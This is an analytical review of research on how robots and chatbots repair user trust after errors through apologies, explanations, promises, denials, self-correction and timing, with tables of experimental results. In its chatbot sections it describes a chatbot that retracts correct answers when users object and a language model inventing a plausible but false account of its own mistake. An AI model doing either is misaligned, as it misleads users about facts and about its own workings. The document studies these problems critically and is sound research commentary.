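The chatbot that told the student 50 is bigger than 5000 could have apologised, explained the mistake, promised to do better or denied making one. Researchers took these four responses from studies of how people repair trust with each other, and have tested them mainly with robots that make scripted mistakes.

Several of the experiments take place in a virtual warehouse, where a robot sometimes brings the wrong box. In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) gave the robot one sentence for each strategy. The intended effects in the table come from *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) and, for explanations, from *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023).

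| Strategy | What the robot said | Intended effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | She thinks better of the robot because it expresses regret and shows her respect |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." | She understands why the error happened |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | She expects the robot to act differently in future |
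| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | She blames something other than the robot |

Few experiments have directly tested these hypotheses about what goes on in the user's mind. An apology also carries a risk, because admitting the error may confirm that the robot is bad at its job. A denial avoids that admission but makes the robot look dishonest if the user saw what happened.

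### Repair compared with silence

Trust often recovers without any repair, as it did among Han and Ko's investors who read no explanation for their loss. In a study that measured trust only before and after an apology, that recovery would look like an effect of the apology. *Repairing Trust in Robots?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, therefore pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that included a group who received no repair. Repair did better than no repair, but the overall effect was small, according to Hindi's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025). Apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told Hindi that current methods "don't work well enough to be useful".

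By a common convention, a small effect is about 0.2 standard deviations. The damage from an error can be far larger. In the 2022 warehouse experiment, people whose robot made an error and stayed silent lost 1.08 points more trust than people whose robot made no error, a difference of 1.76 standard deviations. A repair worth 0.2 standard deviations would recover only about 0.12 of those 1.08 points. (The 0.2 is the conventional benchmark, not the meta-analysis's own estimate.)

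Individual studies appear to conflict more than the pooled result suggests. An earlier review, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), counted three human-robot interaction studies in which apologies repaired trust, two in which they did not and one in which they damaged it. Explanations repaired trust in one study and failed to in five. Denials and promises each succeeded in one study and failed in one.

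One success in six is a surprisingly low rate for a strategy that the meta-analysis ranks among the best. The two papers differ partly because they cover different studies and partly because small experiments often miss small effects. If a repair raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 20 people per group will detect the effect only about one time in ten. With 80 people per group, it will do so about one time in four, and it would need roughly 390 per group to succeed four times in five. Most small studies of a slightly useful repair would therefore report that it failed. Pooling the data is more reliable than counting successes, although it can't correct for unpublished null results.

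Some of the variation is probably real. Denials need some doubt about what happened. In the review, both studies that tested denials on their own involved self-driving cars. Denials worked in the study that described events in audio clips but failed in the one that showed them on video. Esterwood and Robert suggest that the audio left more to the imagination. One study in the review also found that explanations worked less well after more severe failures.

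An apology can also affect one basis for trust without affecting another. In the experiment where apologies did damage, they lowered people's opinion of the robot's performance but not of its integrity. Explanations in the same experiment didn't improve either opinion, though they made the robot seem less deceitful. A study that averages such ratings into one trust score could easily find no effect.

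Published accounts conflict on when a robot should try to repair trust. The review reports that apologies and promises work better soon after a failure than later, and cites *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), in which a robot that had led people the wrong way then guided them during a simulated emergency. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that in an experiment of this kind, fewer people followed the robot out of the building when the repair came after its mistake than when it came during the emergency. On that account, a repair works best when the user next has to decide whether to trust the robot. This is plausible, because the user may not be thinking of an earlier apology when making that decision.

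### Repeated errors and broken promises

Most users will see a system fail more than once, so Esterwood and Robert built repeated errors into the warehouse task. The robot brings ten boxes, one at a time. The participant checks each box's serial number against the number on a monitor, then approves or rejects the box. The third, sixth and ninth boxes are wrong. After each error, the robot repeats its sentence or, in the comparison group, stays silent. Participants rate their trust before and after every error.

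The World Economic Forum (2023) reported on a warehouse experiment with 240 people in which none of the four strategies fully restored trust after three errors. *When Robots Say No* points out that trust may not have had time to recover before the next error.

Full recovery of trust would also have been a mistake. The first error lowered the robot's record from 100% (two right out of two) to 67%, the second from 80% (four out of five) to 67%, and the third from 75% (six out of eight) to 67%. A participant who judged the robot only by its record would have lowered her estimate by the same amounts. Words that restored her original trust would have made her estimate less accurate, since the robot was right 70% of the time.

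The evidence is less clear on whether repairs lose their effect when repeated. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises do less to restore a robot's perceived ability and integrity as errors accumulate. However, in the 400-person experiment in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, allowing each strategy's effect to vary from one error to the next did not significantly improve the statistical model. In the smaller 2022 experiment, the effects varied but did not steadily weaken. The differences between strategies came closest to statistical significance after the first error, and attitudes to robots affected the results only after the second.

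Esterwood and Robert suggest that people are still working out how much to trust the robot at the first error, have decided by the second, and reconsider at the third. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and an experiment with 20 people per group can produce such a pattern by chance.

Promises are riskier than other repairs when errors recur. The warehouse robot promises to get the right box next time. It brings two right boxes, then a wrong one, and makes the same promise again. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which trust fell more sharply when a robot failed after making a promise than when it failed after a simpler repair. A promise raises the user's expectations, and failures tend to reduce trust more when she expected success. She may also see the second wrong box as a failure of integrity as well as competence, because the robot broke its promise.

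A promise is safer when the user has some reason to believe it. *Having the Right Attitude* describes an earlier experiment in which promises did not repair trust on their own but did when the robot also gave an explanation. Another experiment by the same researchers found that promises made a robot seem more benevolent but no more able or honest, so people apparently did not believe that it would improve. In the World Economic Forum's report, Esterwood also advises that robots should master a task before trying to win back trust in how they do it.

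After repeated failures, compensation may repair trust better than words. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly violated participants' trust, and compensation was the most effective way to repair it. Compensation also made people more willing to work with the robot again and reduced their discomfort. It has an advantage over an apology because the user benefits even if she doubts that the robot is sorry.

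### Who responds to an apology or a promise?

An apology expresses regret, so it may do little for someone who thinks a robot cannot regret anything. Esterwood and Robert tested this idea in the 400-person experiment, which had five equal groups. The robot erred in four of them, then apologised in one, made a promise in another, denied the error in a third and stayed silent in the fourth. It made no errors in the fifth group.

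After a short training session, participants rated how much the robot seemed to have conscious experience (emotions and states such as fear, hunger and pain) and intentional agency (the ability to plan, reason and pursue goals). The researchers expected repairs to be more effective when people saw more of either quality in the robot, because an apology seems to need a capacity for regret and a promise seems to need an intention to change.

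The table shows how much the change in trust after an error differed for each extra point of perceived conscious experience. A positive figure means that people who attributed more conscious experience to the robot lost less trust.

| Robot's response | Change per point | Difference from silence (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.15 | – |
| Apology | 0.44 | 0.29 (0.04 to 0.54) |
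| Denial | 0.32 | 0.17 (−0.06 to 0.41) |
| Promise | −0.01 | −0.16 (−0.45 to 0.13) |

Esterwood and Robert's evidence supports their conclusion that apologies work better when people think a robot has experiences. They concluded the same about denials, but the evidence doesn't support that. The estimate for denials, 0.32, is clearly different from zero but not from the estimate for silence, which is the comparison that matters. Perceived agency made no detectable difference to how well any strategy worked, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that a promise depends on belief in the robot's intentions.

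The researchers also removed and replaced 296 people who failed attention checks, about 43% of everyone they recruited. Some of these checks came with the trust questions during the task, after people had heard their robot's repairs. If one repair strategy made people more likely to stop paying attention, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

A designer could use the finding by making a robot seem more capable of feeling, although this would not help it pick the right boxes more often. Esterwood and Robert note that past research has made robots seem this way with a friendly manner and with descriptions of their emotions. They also warn that doing so may be deceptive, and that an effective repair can lead people to trust a robot that cannot do any better.

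In *Having the Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert examined whether people who start out sceptical of working with robots in general are more likely to discount a robot's attempts to repair trust. Before the task, 100 participants rated their attitudes to working with robots, including whether they would enjoy it. They then worked with a robot that used one of the four strategies or stayed silent.

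No strategy had a statistically significant advantage after any of the three errors. After the second error, among people whose robot made a promise, those with a more positive attitude lost less trust. Attitude had a significantly larger effect in that group than among people whose robot denied the error or said nothing. Attitude had no detectable effect on how well the strategies worked after the first and third errors.

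This resembles discounting, since people with a low opinion of robots seem to have given the promise less weight. Participants completed the attitude questionnaire before they received the promise, so their reactions to it cannot have shaped their answers. Such an influence is possible in the investment game and the fact-checking study, which measured trust only after people had seen the explanations.

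The evidence is thin. The promise group had 20 people, and the researchers found the pattern at only one of the three errors they tested. The comparison with silence was barely significant (p = 0.049). People with positive attitudes also tended to lose more trust when the robot said nothing, so part of the contrast may come from disappointment at the silence rather than belief in the promise. Liking robots in general is also different from trusting a particular one. The researchers counted every rise in trust after an error as zero, so they could not have detected a repair that left people more trusting than before.

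Esterwood and Robert explain the result with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Someone who likes robots and then sees one fail can ease the discomfort by accepting a promise that it will do better. They expected a robot's explanations to work the same way but found no sign of this. They also did not measure dissonance. A simpler account is that people who already think robots are capable find the promise more believable.

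*Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found a similar pattern for apologies, which worked better on people who are generally inclined to trust. But in the 400-person warehouse experiment, such people also lost more trust after a failure. Each extra point of general inclination to trust went with a drop about 0.38 points larger, perhaps because these people started with more trust to lose. People who start with little trust may lose less of it but be harder to win back with words.

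### Trust repair as persuasion

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira, 2023) offers one explanation for these mixed results. It treats repair as persuasion, because trust is an attitude and a repair is an attempt to change it, and applies the elaboration likelihood model. A repair takes the central route when it contains real information about the error and the user thinks it through, and the peripheral route when it contains little information and the user accepts it at face value.

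An explanation usually suits the central route, while an apology or denial usually suits the peripheral one. But the route also depends on the user. Pak and Rovira give the example of a self-driving car that swerves and then apologises without saying why. A passenger who saw the car swerve around a pothole can supply the explanation herself, so even a bare apology can lead her to think about the cause. A passenger who is tired or busy may ignore the content of a detailed explanation and notice only that it was worded politely.

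The theory predicts that trust regained by the central route should last longer and better resist later challenges. Informative repairs should become more effective with repetition, and apologies less so. Heavy workloads, distractions and delays should weaken the central route but matter less for apologies. If so, two experiments could test the same explanation and get opposite results because one measured trust later than the other or gave participants more to do.

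The theory also implies that the content of a repair matters, and researchers use the word "explanation" for very different statements. The warehouse robot's explanation, that it had the wrong serial number, told participants only what they could already see on the screen. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used fuller explanations after a wrong delivery. In the short one, the robot said it had mixed up the room numbers. In the long one, it said that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a staff member had now cleaned the lens. The long version gives the user a cause, a remedy and a reason to expect fewer errors. If an experiment finds that the warehouse robot's explanation has no effect, that is weak evidence about more informative explanations.

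*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) also suggests that the content of an explanation matters. People's views of a partner's ability, benevolence and integrity all recovered when it explained that a failure was due to an error, but only its perceived ability recovered when it explained that the failure was due to a choice. The results were similar for human and robot partners. Both explanations gave a cause, so the amount of information alone cannot explain the difference. Even a clear and true explanation may give the user a reason for distrust if it describes a deliberate choice.

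The predictions about repetition have little support so far. In the 400-person warehouse experiment, apologies showed no clear sign of losing their effect from one error to the next. Borrowing these predictions from research on advertising and speeches is also a problem, because people can hear an advertisement or speech several times without anything contradicting it, while a robot repeats an explanation only because it has failed again. If the robot attributes an error to a smudged camera, reports that someone has cleaned the lens and then makes the same error, the user has good reason to believe the explanation less the second time.

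Pak and Rovira use the theory to suggest plausible explanations for the results of a sample of existing studies, judging how much information each repair contained and how distracted the participants probably were. These explanations are hard to test because the route depends on how the user processed the repair, which few experiments measured. Without that measurement, one can always say that people didn't think about an explanation that failed, or that they did think about an apology that had a lasting effect. A proper test would assign people to a long or an empty explanation and to a light or heavy workload, then measure trust immediately and a week later. The theory predicts that the long explanation will work best under a light workload and that its advantage will last at least a week.

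### From scripted robots to chatbots in daily use

The 2022 review excluded chatbots, so its findings concern physical machines. Han and Ko's study of investment advice is closer to what the student experienced. The explanations it tested made almost no difference to trust one round after the loss, which fits the small average effect in the robot studies.

Most of these experiments measured trust by questionnaire, not by what people did next. Of the 22 studies in the review, 19 assessed trust (which in some cases included compliance), seven acceptance of the robot and two performance. The warehouse task was a poor measure of reliance because anyone could compare the two serial numbers, so trusting and suspicious participants would both reject the wrong box and score the point.

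The evacuation study is more informative here because people had to decide whether to follow the robot. *I don't believe you* (2019) also measured behaviour and found that people were more likely to retaliate against a robot that denied an act of dishonesty. Neither measure shows whether a repair helped people follow a machine when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

Asking users which apology they prefer would be a poor way to test whether apologies repair trust. People may like a warm apology without trusting the system more, and even if they do trust it more, they may not use it better. Exam participants in Palod and colleagues' study judged answers less accurately when they found a reasoning trace helpful, and there is no obvious reason to expect users' liking for an apology to be a better guide to its effects.

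The stakes were also low. Warehouse participants earned at least $15 an hour for a 15- to 25-minute session and lost points for mistakes. In the 400-person experiment, the highest scorers won a $5 bonus. Someone who has sent a client a report containing figures a chatbot invented has lost more than that, and the review's finding on severe failures suggests that an explanation would repair less of her trust. She may also have used the chatbot hundreds of times, in which case an apology should do little to raise or lower her trust. The warehouse results probably apply better to new users, who have less experience to judge the chatbot by.

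Chatbots also use more fluent language than the warehouse robot. If that leads users to attribute feelings to them, the mind-perception result suggests that their apologies will be more effective than a robot's. That would be concerning, because users would regain trust based on a belief about the chatbot's feelings rather than any change in its accuracy.

A chatbot may be even less able to keep a promise than the warehouse robot. One user's correction does not normally change the underlying model, although some products store notes that carry over to later conversations. If the chatbot had promised the student never to confuse two numbers again, it might have had no way to keep that promise. Its explanations may also be less reliable. The experimenters decided why their robots failed, so the stated cause was true within the scenario. But a language model can write a convincing account of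 its own mistake that has nothing to do with what caused it, just as its stated reasons for an answer can leave out what influenced that answer. An invented cause would mislead a user who relied on it to predict the next error.

A warehouse participant knows that the box is wrong, but a chatbot's errors are often harder to see. The user may only suspect that an answer is wrong, as the student did when the chatbot correctly told her that three bases encode an amino acid. If she had objected and the chatbot had insisted on three, its reply would have looked like a denial, but it would have been right. If it had apologized and switched to four, she would have been pleased but left with a wrong answer.

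When a user objects to a chatbot's answer, its response is evidence about who is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot apologises after 95% of objections when it was wrong and 80% when it was right. A user who thinks there is an even chance that it was wrong should raise that to only 54% after an apology. If the chatbot apologised in just 50% of the cases where it was right, she should raise it to 66%. Standing by the answer would be more informative, and should leave her 80% confident that the answer was right with the first chatbot and 91% with the second. These calculations assume that she knows how often the chatbot apologises when it was right and when it was wrong, which few users do. Still, someone who has watched it apologise for correct answers has good reason to ignore its next apology.

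## Do corrections and later good performance repair trust better than words?

An apology gives a doubtful user little evidence that a system will be reliable, because a system that will fail again can apologise as easily as one that won't. A long run of right answers is better evidence, because an unreliable system can't produce one so easily and the user can check the answers herself.

In a made-up example, a reliable system is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 60% of the time. After a failure, a user thinks there is a 20% chance that her system is reliable. If both kinds of system always promise to improve, a promise should not change her estimate. Five right answers in a row should raise it to 71%, because a reliable system does that 77% of the time and an unreliable one only 8%. Another wrong answer straight afterwards should lower it to 24%.

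Later good performance repairs trust only if the user is still using the system and can tell that its answers are right. A correction falls somewhere between words and performance because it is a statement the user can check, and a system that never detects its own mistakes cannot produce one.

### A chatbot that corrects itself

In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 online participants chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk. Drew made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't sleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed it and, after more small talk, received a correction. The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to get the correction from a webpage, 40 from Drew and 40 from "Dr. Kerry", an expert chatbot. Participants then rated Drew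 on seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections changed people's minds by about the same amount, but participants rated Drew about 0.8 points (roughly 0.6 standard deviations) higher when it corrected itself. This effect isn't comparable to the much smaller average effect of verbal repairs on robots, because the robot studies compared a repair with no repair, while everyone in Sen and Lee's comparison groups learned from someone else that Drew was wrong.

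Sen and Lee think self-correction shows an ability to find and fix mistakes, whereas an outside correction shows only that Drew was wrong. Participants' comments fit this explanation. One said Drew's willingness to check its own statements made it seem more honest. Another, in the expert group, decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie", mistaking a competence failure for an integrity failure.

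A simpler possibility is that people credit whoever supplies the right information. Participants rated Dr. Kerry at 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise, close to the scores Drew received after correcting itself. Drew also acknowledged the mistake in only one of the three groups. A useful fourth group would have seen the webpage's correction and then heard Drew accept it.

Sen and Lee also found that the bond between user and chatbot mattered. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. The difference between the Drew and Dr. Kerry groups was significant, but the same test on the published figures puts the difference between the Drew and webpage groups at only about 1.7 standard errors. A model based on four measures of the relationship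 supposedly explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change. But its statistics seem to match a regression with no constant term, and on that measure, predicting the average change for everyone would score about 75%.

The claim that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility goes beyond the evidence. Nobody rated Drew's trustworthiness before the correction, so the study can't show how far trust fell or how much of it came back. Some participants in the self-correction group said their trust had not fully returned, but there is no figure for the shortfall. The published tests also imply that the analysis covered 102 of the 120 participants, and the groups may no longer be fully comparable if the corrections affected who dropped out.

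### The corrections dilemma

Sen and Lee connect their results to what Freitag, Gochee and colleagues called the "corrections dilemma" in 2024. When a news outlet retracts a story, readers end up with more accurate beliefs but trust the outlet less. The retraction replaces a false belief, but it also reveals an error that many readers would never have noticed.

The loss of trust can be reasonable, because users have learned of a real error. But it gives a chatbot's maker a reason not to disclose errors, especially ones users can't detect.

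Sen and Lee present self-correction as a way to fix beliefs without losing credibility. To show that self-correction escapes the dilemma, they would have needed a group in which nobody mentioned Drew's error. People in that group would have had no reason to mark Drew down, and might well have rated it higher than the people it corrected did. So a company that cares only about ratings could still prefer to leave errors unmentioned.

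A self-correction, like an apology, means little from a chatbot that also retracts correct answers whenever a user objects. Drew never retracted a correct answer.

Corrections from outside don't seem to restore trust in human advisers either. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) reversed the roles, with an AI correcting an academic adviser. A follow-up, *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), reports that the adviser's failure lowered trust in the adviser even when the AI corrected the error. Trust in the AI depended comparatively little on the adviser's performance, so the AI did not clearly gain trust by making the correction, whereas Dr. Kerry may have.

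### Good performance, with and without a message

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) compared renewed good performance alone with the same performance plus a message. Half of the 300 participants classified shapes with a simulated AI, and half classified animals. Some items were familiar, such as cats and rectangles, but others were obscure animals or invented shapes for which participants could not judge the AI's answers.

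The AI was right on eight of the first ten items, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. The drop in accuracy lowered trust by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. Before the last ten items, one group saw no message, while each of the others saw an apology, a denial, a promise or an announcement that engineers had updated the underlying model. Each group had 30 people for each task.

Pareek and colleagues report that good performance alone restored only some of the lost trust. The table shows how much trust each message added or subtracted. The figures come from the published comparisons, either directly or by subtraction, and each has a standard error of about 0.18.

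| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

An apology may have helped a little. Neither of its figures is conclusive alone, but together they are about 2.2 standard errors above zero. The promise added nothing, even though the AI kept it. That result is informative because none of the studies of promised reform reviewed in *AI Apology* (2024) had tested a system that then improved. One of them, by Albayram and colleagues, tested a broken promise, which raised trust at first but lowered it substantially when the system failed to improve.

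The announcement of a model update was the most effective message. It was followed by a six-second wait to make it convincing, but there was no real model to update, and every group saw the same improvement. Sen and Lee count the announcement as an action, citing it as evidence that demonstrating an improvement persuades people more than promising one, but it was only another message. It also raised trust above its level after the first ten items, although the AI was no more accurate than it had been then. A company could make the same announcement after changing nothing, and users would find out only if they could see the next errors.

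Participants did pay attention to the AI's performance where they could judge it. When it had just identified a familiar item correctly, their odds of accepting its answer on the next unfamiliar item were about 1.6 times as high. Using answers one can check to judge those one can't is sensible if the AI's skill on easy items carries over to hard ones. The student could test a chatbot on sums she can do herself, but the results would tell her little about how well it answers genetics questions.

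Trust in a language model can lag behind its record. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Trust fell immediately, then recovered far more slowly than participants' ratings of how reliable the answers were. Some people still expressed distrust 17 questions later. In the illustrative model of trust described earlier, about eight successes make up for one failure.

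Participants also received either confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give feedback and exercise some control. Recovery followed the same curve in all three groups. Since everyone received one of the three, the experiment can't show whether all three helped equally or none helped.

### Now or at the next decision?

Accounts differ on when a robot should apologise, but waiting clearly worked better in the original experiment. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had online participants follow a robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot led some of them there directly and others by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out by following the robot or finding their own way. Of those the robot had led directly, 71% followed it, compared with only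 24% of those it had taken on a detour.

An apology or promise significantly raised that 24% when it came during the emergency, but not when it came immediately after the detour. *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) reports 40% for early repairs and 79% for late ones, with a similar gap when the experiment was repeated (23% and 70%).

Robinette and colleagues suspect that people give little weight to a promise about "next time" because there may not be one, while a promise about "this time" is concrete. The direct comparison of early and late promises supports this. For apologies, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.089).

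Nayyar and Wagner looked for other causes. When the late message appeared for only three seconds, 53% followed the robot, which suggests that people had to take the message in. When the researchers shortened the questionnaire between the detour and the alarm, 33% followed the robot after an early repair and 58% after a late one. The gap was narrower, as it would be if memories of both the apology and the mistake were fading, but these changes were within the range of chance. Without an emergency, timing made no clear difference (42% and 50%).

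The size of the timing effect is doubtful because both teams excluded people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. A late message floated above the robot, so anyone who ran straight for the exit sign might not have read it and would then have been excluded. The original experiment kept 67 of roughly 120 people in the two groups with a late apology or promise. If none of the excluded people followed the robot, the true rate of following it was about 44% instead of 79%. Even under this extreme assumption, the rate is well above 24%, so late repairs probably work, though less well than the published rates imply.

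One late message gave a reason instead of an apology or a promise. The robot said, "This exit is closer", and significantly more people followed it than after a detour with no message. The exit was about as far away as the marked one, but participants accepted the claim without checking it, as people in a burning building might. A well-timed reason can therefore persuade people to comply whether or not it is true.

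*When Robots Say No* tested an explanation given at the moment of the trust violation. In a firefighting game, 38 players worked with a robot that refused a request for help halfway through. The robot told half of them only "I'm busy" and told the other half that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. It returned after 30 seconds and cooperated normally from then on. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout.

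| Robot's reply | Before refusal | Just after | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to soften the initial drop in trust. By the end, trust had almost fully recovered among players who received the explanation. Among the others, the robot's later cooperation alone had restored about half of the lost trust. The longer questionnaire gives weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Trust scores fell from before the game to after it by 6.35 points in the "I'm busy" group and 5.79 in the explanation group. The researchers stress that only the "I'm busy" group's fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size.

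The explanation also gave players reason to think the robot had done the right thing, but no explanation could justify the claim that 50 is bigger than 5000. "I'm busy" is also a curt reply, so some of the gap may reflect players' annoyance at it.

These results suggest that a chatbot should repeat an apology or explanation when the user next has to decide whether to rely on it. It should correct a wrong answer sooner, because the user may already be acting on that answer.

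### Letting users adjust the answer

Another way to win back users is to give them some control over the output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, in three studies that paid participants for accurate forecasts. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm that experts had built. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only very small changes.

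A tight limit on adjustments is useful because it caps the harm they can do. Suppose the algorithm's forecasts are wrong by 20 points on average, the user's own are wrong by 30, and she may move each forecast by up to 5. Even if every adjustment is in the wrong direction, her average error will be at most 25 points, still better than working alone. With no limit, she could replace the algorithm's forecasts with her own.

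Control increased use, but it may not have restored trust. A user may accept an algorithm she still doubts because she can correct what looks wrong. Martell and colleagues measured trust and found no advantage for user feedback and control over confidence scores or explanations. The tasks also differ, because a user can change a forecast from 70 to 68, but an answer to a trivia question is either right or wrong. The student could not have made a small adjustment to "three bases". The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is probably a draft that the user can edit.

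Giving people a choice about what happens next may work in a similar way. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* describes an online survey in which Lee and colleagues compared apologies, compensation and a set of options after a robot's error. Options and apologies both left people more willing to use the service again than compensation did, but only apologies made the robot seem more competent.

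### After weeks, or after giving up

None of these experiments followed people for weeks. Sen and Lee's participants met Drew once and saw one error, and the firefighting game lasted about 20 minutes. Trust that returns within a session might fade by the next day, or the memory of the error might fade first. The experiments also didn't test whether a second or third self-correction still helps. By then, a user might reasonably conclude that the chatbot is wrong too often.

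A more serious gap is that most of these studies required participants to keep looking at the AI's answers to finish, so they don't cover people who stop using a system and never see it improve. Esterwood raised this problem about robots in the World Economic Forum's report, noting that a robot that could do better after a mistake may never get the chance.

Data from a company's remaining users would overstate how much trust has recovered. Suppose a failure leaves 60 of 100 users with trust of 3 out of 10 and the other 40 with trust of 5. The 60 leave and their trust stays at 3, while the 40 keep using the system and their trust rises to 7 as it improves. A survey of current users would show trust of 7, but the average across all 100 is 4.6. To measure recovery, researchers would have to keep surveying the people who left, and invite a random selection of them back to see whether better performance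 changes their minds.

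## What changes when the failure looks like dishonesty?

The chatbot that put 50 above 5000 looked incompetent. Suppose it had instead told the student that it had checked its DNA answer in her textbook, and she then found out that it had no access to the book. The answer would still be right, but she would probably feel it had lied to her, and she would have reason to doubt anything it said about its sources.

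*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why people excuse one bad performance more readily than one dishonest act. It draws on a 1979 theory by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. People assume that a skilled person sometimes does badly, for lack of effort or opportunity, but that an unskilled person can't do well. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of skill and don't read much into one failure. The assumption is reversed for honesty. People expect dishonest people to behave honestly when it suits them or when someone is watching, but they don't expect honest people to cheat. They therefore treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of bad character, while giving little weight to one honest act.

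Bayes' theorem gives the same result with made-up numbers. Suppose competent advisers get 20% of hard questions wrong and incompetent ones 60%, while honest advisers deceive a client 1% of the time and dishonest ones 30%. A client who is 90% sure of her adviser's competence should drop to 75% after one wrong answer, and two right answers would bring her back above 90%. A client who is 90% sure of her adviser's honesty should drop to 23% after one deception, and it would take ten honest dealings to bring her back above 90%.

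The lenient half of this theory may apply less to machines. A program doesn't get tired or stop trying, so users have fewer innocent explanations for a bad answer. That could be one reason an automated aid's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did.

### The accused accountant

In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, 200 business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a recorded job interview. The recruiter mentioned that the candidate's references said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she had not known the tax code well enough, and in the other she had done it deliberately. The candidate either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics, with neither side offering any proof.

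In a second experiment, 444 students also read, after the interview, that a state accountancy board had audited the candidate's files and found her either guilty or innocent. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Charge and reply | Integrity, unproven | Integrity, guilty | Integrity, innocent | Would hire, unproven | Would hire, guilty | Would hire, innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
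| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 5.34 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 5.20 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 5.07 | 4.22 | 2.85 | 5.31 |
| Deliberate, apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.39 | 3.57 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Deliberate, denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 5.30 | 4.45 | 2.82 | 5.67 |

While the charge was unproven, denial worked better against an accusation of deliberate misreporting, and apology worked better against an accusation of ignorance. The evidence for denial is stronger. Denying deliberate misreporting raised willingness to hire by 0.88 points, nearly three times the standard error, while apologising for ignorance raised it by only 0.34 points, which could be chance. The apology did clearly make the candidate seem more honest, but it hardly changed how competent she looked (4.56, against 4.46 for denial).

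It matters that participants were judging a stranger on a second-hand accusation, and that her alleged mistake had not harmed them. Denial could work because she might have been telling the truth.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the pattern held after the board ruled, but they averaged the results for candidates found guilty and candidates found innocent. When the board found the candidate guilty of a deliberate offence, people rated her integrity about the same whether she had denied it or apologised, but they were much less willing to hire her if she had denied it (2.82 against 4.07).

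### False denials and lasting damage

These results could tempt a guilty party to lie. A candidate who had misreported deliberately, and cared only about getting the job, would gain 0.88 points from a denial if the truth never came out and lose 1.25 points if it did. Lying would therefore help the candidate on average if the chance of exposure was below about 41%, though this estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments. The integrity ratings are more troubling, because exposed liars were rated no lower than candidates who confessed. Kim and colleagues warn about this and suggest that managers should reward honest admissions more or punish lies more harshly.

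The calculation leaves out the manager, who ends up employing someone likely to misreport again. A false denial does the most harm when people believe it, because they go on relying on someone they should be checking. The same is true when a company denies a real fault in its AI system. The company may also be less likely than the accountant to get away with it, since a system leaves records and other users can often repeat the test that exposed the fault.

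Users also deal with a system many times, and deception is especially harmful in a continuing relationship. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of an investment game. In each round, a player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The partner followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Players saw the partner's choice even in rounds when they kept their money.

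Half the players received a false message before each of the first two rounds, such as "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you." Before round three, players received a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or no message. The table shows how each message changed the estimated probability of passing the money.

| Message | Round 3 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deception | 0.00 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
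| Promise, no earlier deception | +0.58 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Promise after deception | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
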